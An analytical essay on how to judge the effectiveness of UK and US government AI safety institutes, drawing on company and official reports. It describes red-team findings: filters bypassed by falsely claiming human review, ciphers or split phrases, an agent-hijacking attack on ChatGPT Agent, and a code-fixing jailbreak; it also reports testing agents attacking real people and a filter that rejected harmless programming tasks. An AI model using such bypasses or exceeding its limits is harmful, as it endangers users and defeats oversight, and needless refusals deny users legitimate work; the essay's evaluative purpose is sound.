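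Resources are the easiest to measure, because governments publish budgets and institutes can count their staff. Outputs are harder, since someone has to decide what counts as a test or a flaw. To judge whether a finding changed a company's behaviour, an outsider has to know what the company would have done without it, and usually only the company knows that.

An institute's effect on risk is the hardest to measure, because the disasters that governments fear most are rare. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic AI-assisted attack is 2 per cent a year, and an institute halves it to 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without an attack would be about 82 per cent without the institute and 90 per cent with it. A decade without an attack would therefore be very weak evidence that the institute had worked, even if it had halved the risk.

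### Compared with what?

The simplest way to judge an institute is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. Developers would still have tested their own models, so the institute deserves credit only for finding flaws that they would have missed or found later.

Private evaluators are a tougher comparison because companies already hire them. An institute could measure what it adds by having a private team search the same model separately. If the institute finds 12 flaws and the private team finds 10, with six in common, then the institute alone found six of the 16 known flaws. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of the total number of flaws, 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, which would leave four that neither team found. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is probably too low, since both teams tend to find the easy flaws first.

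The third comparison is with a regulator, which could order a company to fix a flaw or delay a launch. Its orders might achieve more than an institute's advice, but they could also keep useful models off the market for weak reasons.

### What the institutes and companies report

Most of the available figures come from the institutes' own governments or from the companies they test. Beaumont (2025), who was then AISI's director, gives the institute's totals in *Our 2025 year in review*. The most detailed company accounts are OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on the same day in September.

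| Measure | AISI | US centre | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | More than 30 models by December 2025 (Beaumont) | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 (NIST) | Only for the models that someone has named |
| Flaws found | "Dozens" in 2025 (Beaumont), including over a dozen reports to OpenAI | Two in ChatGPT Agent (OpenAI); no total | Partly, from companies' accounts |
| Safeguards changed before release | Some at OpenAI and Anthropic; no total | Some at Anthropic; no total | Partly, from companies' accounts |
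| Releases delayed because of findings | None made public | None made public | No |
| Use by government | Advice to companies and regulators, according to a minister | Agreement to support testing for federal purchasing (NIST) | Only that it happened |
| Outside use of tools | Inspect, used by several institutes and non-profits (Cavanaugh and Camilleri) | No figure | Mostly, because the software is public |

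AISI's count of the models it has tested is hard to interpret. The UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026) update put it at 30 in January, and the annual report that DSIT published in July, covering the year to March, still gave it as "more than 30". AISI hasn't listed these models or said how long it had with each. The American figure counts evaluations, so it could include one model several times.

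A higher count doesn't make an institute more useful either, since South Korea's 42 evaluations all came after the models' release.

The counts of flaws vary even more. Beaumont says an exercise with the security company Grey Swan identified "62,000 vulnerabilities". These appear to be the 62,000 harmful behaviours that testers produced in 1.8 million attempts, so they are successful attacks, not separate flaws. Another 1.8 million attempts might have doubled the total without uncovering a new flaw.

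OpenAI's much smaller number is more informative because the company described what it did about the reports. It fixed some of the flaws in the product itself, changed how it enforced its policies and trained some of its filters further. AISI had also found settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering the company's checks.

Anthropic published no count, but gave examples. Its early filters let harmful material through if the text falsely claimed that a person had already reviewed it. Testers also got past the filters by writing requests in cipher or splitting a harmful phrase into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic said it had patched the first flaw and that the others led to improvements. It didn't separate the work done before the models' release from the work done after.

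A developer's system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, can be a second source. Transformer reported that the cards for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list flaws that AISI found and none that the US centre found. But a system card is the company's own account and may leave out findings the company ignored.

The official accounts of the 2025 work add little independent evidence. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* and a notice from NIST both refer readers to the two companies' posts for details, so the public evidence for the improvements comes mainly from the companies that made them.

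Publications are the easiest output to check. Between February and late October 2026, UK AISI published about 40 blog posts, about six of which reported how named models had performed. The government also counted ten papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. The US centre, CAISI, has published far fewer evaluations than the 40 it had completed by May. But its report on GLM-5.2 describes the benchmarks and test set-up, so a researcher who downloads the model can try to repeat the evaluation.

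### Decisions that used the findings

In June 2026 a British minister told MPs that AISI had tested Mythos and Fable before launch. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) reports that the government had also worked with the NCSC to advise companies and regulators on the risks, particularly from Mythos. This is one of the few public cases in which ministers linked a test of a particular model to something the government did next.

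The advice relied heavily on basic precautions, which the minister said would work against many of the new capabilities. The NCSC had recommended such precautions for years, so AISI's tests probably made the advice more urgent without changing much of its content. To find out whether the advice reduced risk, the government would have to know how many companies acted on it.

Other uses are harder to trace. Beaumont writes that AISI ran exercises and briefings to help officials plan for new AI abilities and respond faster in a crisis. The exercises may have been valuable, but he doesn't name a decision that came out of them.

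In the United States, the centre has agreed to help the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, evaluate models when it buys them for USAi, a government AI service. The effect on purchasing could become the easiest to measure, because the agency could record each time a test result led it to reject a model or ask for changes.

The official scorecard for DSIT, AISI's former ministry, could not show whether the institute was working. DSIT included AISI in an outcome called "technology you can trust", which it tracked with one indicator, the share of adults who had recently encountered potentially harmful content or behaviour online. That share was 66 per cent in summer 2025, and it need not change even if AISI prevented a biological attack.

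### One case from finding to fix

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could use websites and a computer on a person's behalf. The US centre, then called CAISI, found a way to take control of it. Readers can follow most of the case through OpenAI's account.

1. CAISI got early access to the product and learned how it worked.
2. After the release, its testers found two ordinary software flaws. At first they thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker.
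3. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack. They also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help with the search.
4. The full attack worked about half the time. In some circumstances, it would have let a skilled attacker control the computer that the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in.
5. CAISI told OpenAI immediately, and the company fixed the problem within one business day.

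The centre's contribution is clear up to the point where the flaws were fixed. OpenAI named the team that found them, described its method and had little reason to invent a weakness in its own product. The third step also suggests that the centre added something unusual, since a software security team working alone might have dismissed the flaws as harmless.

The effect on risk is much less certain. OpenAI didn't say when the attack was discovered, so outsiders can't tell how long customers were exposed. It also didn't estimate how soon another tester or a criminal would have found the same attack. If OpenAI's own staff were about to find it, CAISI saved a few days, but if nobody else was looking, CAISI may have prevented a serious breach. This case doesn't count as a safeguard changed before release, because the testers attacked the released product, even though they had seen it early.

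AISI's work on the same product has the opposite problem. AISI did influence safeguards before release, but many others were testing them too, so an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement was due to AISI. From May 2025 it tested the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds. VentureBeat reported that 16 biology specialists in OpenAI's own network made 110 attempts to attack the agent, 16 of which exceeded the company's risk thresholds. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards.

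OpenAI also gave AISI help that a real attacker would not get. It shared its AI monitors' reasoning and turned off the system that bans suspicious accounts. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the flaws would have been much harder for malicious users to find, so the number AISI found overstates the danger it removed.

A better sign of progress is the effort needed to break the safeguards. OpenAI says that by the end of the work, AISI needed sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost the account. For certain kinds of malicious request, UK AISI also found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. That is encouraging, but the comparison covers only two models, and AISI still found flaws in every system it tested. The developers built the stronger safeguards, and AISI has not estimated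 how much of the improvement came from its own advice.

### Private testers and government orders

Private testers also find serious flaws, but they too can lose control of their tests. OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, a company that tests its models, reported an incident during hacking challenges on 29 July 2026, the day after AISI detected its own agents attacking real people. This suggests that replacing AISI with a company would not have removed the danger. An assessment should count such incidents against any tester, public or private.

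A public institute's clearest advantages are access to secret knowledge about weapons and a duty to inform ministers. These advantages matter less for ordinary software security. In the ChatGPT Agent case, a good private team could perhaps have found the same attack, though OpenAI credited CAISI's mix of security and AI expertise.

The June 2026 controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggest what a regulator with strong powers might do. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak (quoted in Willison, 2026). The jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. After eighteen days of controls, the company released Fable 5 again with a new filter. The Decoder reported that the filter blocked such requests but also rejected harmless programming tasks more often.

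The order therefore changed a safeguard in a way known to disadvantage customers, but it is unclear how much this improved security, if at all. No public evidence shows that the US centre's tests led to the order. AISI had tested both models before launch, but the government has not said whether AISI found the same jailbreak. By contrast, OpenAI voluntarily fixed the ChatGPT Agent flaws within a day, and a regulator could hardly have acted faster. An order would matter more if a developer disputed a finding, but no such dispute with either institute has become public.

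### What outside reviewers have concluded

Outside reviews mostly cover the first two steps. In May 2024 the House of Commons science committee praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team but expressed "major concern" about its access to developers' future models, Research Professional News reported. More than two years later, the Commons committee responsible for business and science also praised AISI's work but warned that voluntary cooperation didn't guarantee early access. Neither institute appears to have had a published audit of its value for money.

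In November 2026, Cavanaugh and Camilleri called AISI "highly effective", one of the most favourable recent verdicts. Relying on official British sources, they cited the dozens of flaws it had found, the spread of its tools, its success in hiring and the similar bodies that other governments had set up. Staff are a resource, tools are an output, and the similar bodies show that other governments liked the idea. The flaws are the best evidence of an effect among the four, because OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed fixing many of them. "Highly effective" is a fair description of AISI as a tester, but nobody has yet shown how much safer it has made the public.

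The harshest criticism of AISI is about its powers. In the June exchange on Mythos and Fable, an MP called voluntary cooperation "wholly insufficient at this level of capability" and asked for a power to delay or prevent launches. Cooperation had worked in that case, since AISI tested both models in time. The White House's interference that September strengthened the MP's argument, but a British power to stop launches would not by itself have given AISI the models to test.

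AISI has also been slow to answer to Parliament. Byrne (2026) complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September to AISI's director, that the institute had left a July meeting request unconfirmed for almost two months, then offered a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. AISI was dealing with its agent incident for much of that time, which may explain the delay. Even so, the committee was trying to gather evidence for an inquiry, and MPs need such meetings to judge the institute.

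The US centre's worst review, the Associated Press report in November, was too broad in saying that the centre no longer published its research. NIST's list of the centre's work includes an assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August, and later guidance on preparing for incidents and measuring uplift. But the centre's evaluation reports from 2026 cover only Chinese models, so the public has little evidence of how well it assesses American systems, which is the other half of the task NIST gives it.

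### Measures an institute could publish

An institute could publish much better evidence without revealing a weapons question or a working attack. An annual report could include:

- the number of models tested before and after release, and the median number of days testers had with each;
- the number of flaws reported, by severity, and how many the developer fixed before release, fixed later or left open;
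- the share of those flaws that another team had also found;
- the number of times testers recommended a delay or a new safeguard, and how often the developer agreed;
- the hours that experts needed to break each model's safeguards, measured in the same way every year;
- the number of government decisions in which officials recorded using a finding;
- the number of tests in which an agent acted outside its limits, and how long staff took to notice.

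Because there are only a few leading developers, readers might guess which company a bad number belonged to. The institute could combine the companies' results and publish them after a six-month delay, when most of the models would have newer versions. The third measure would cost the most, because a second team would have to search the same models, but it would give the best evidence of what a government institute adds.
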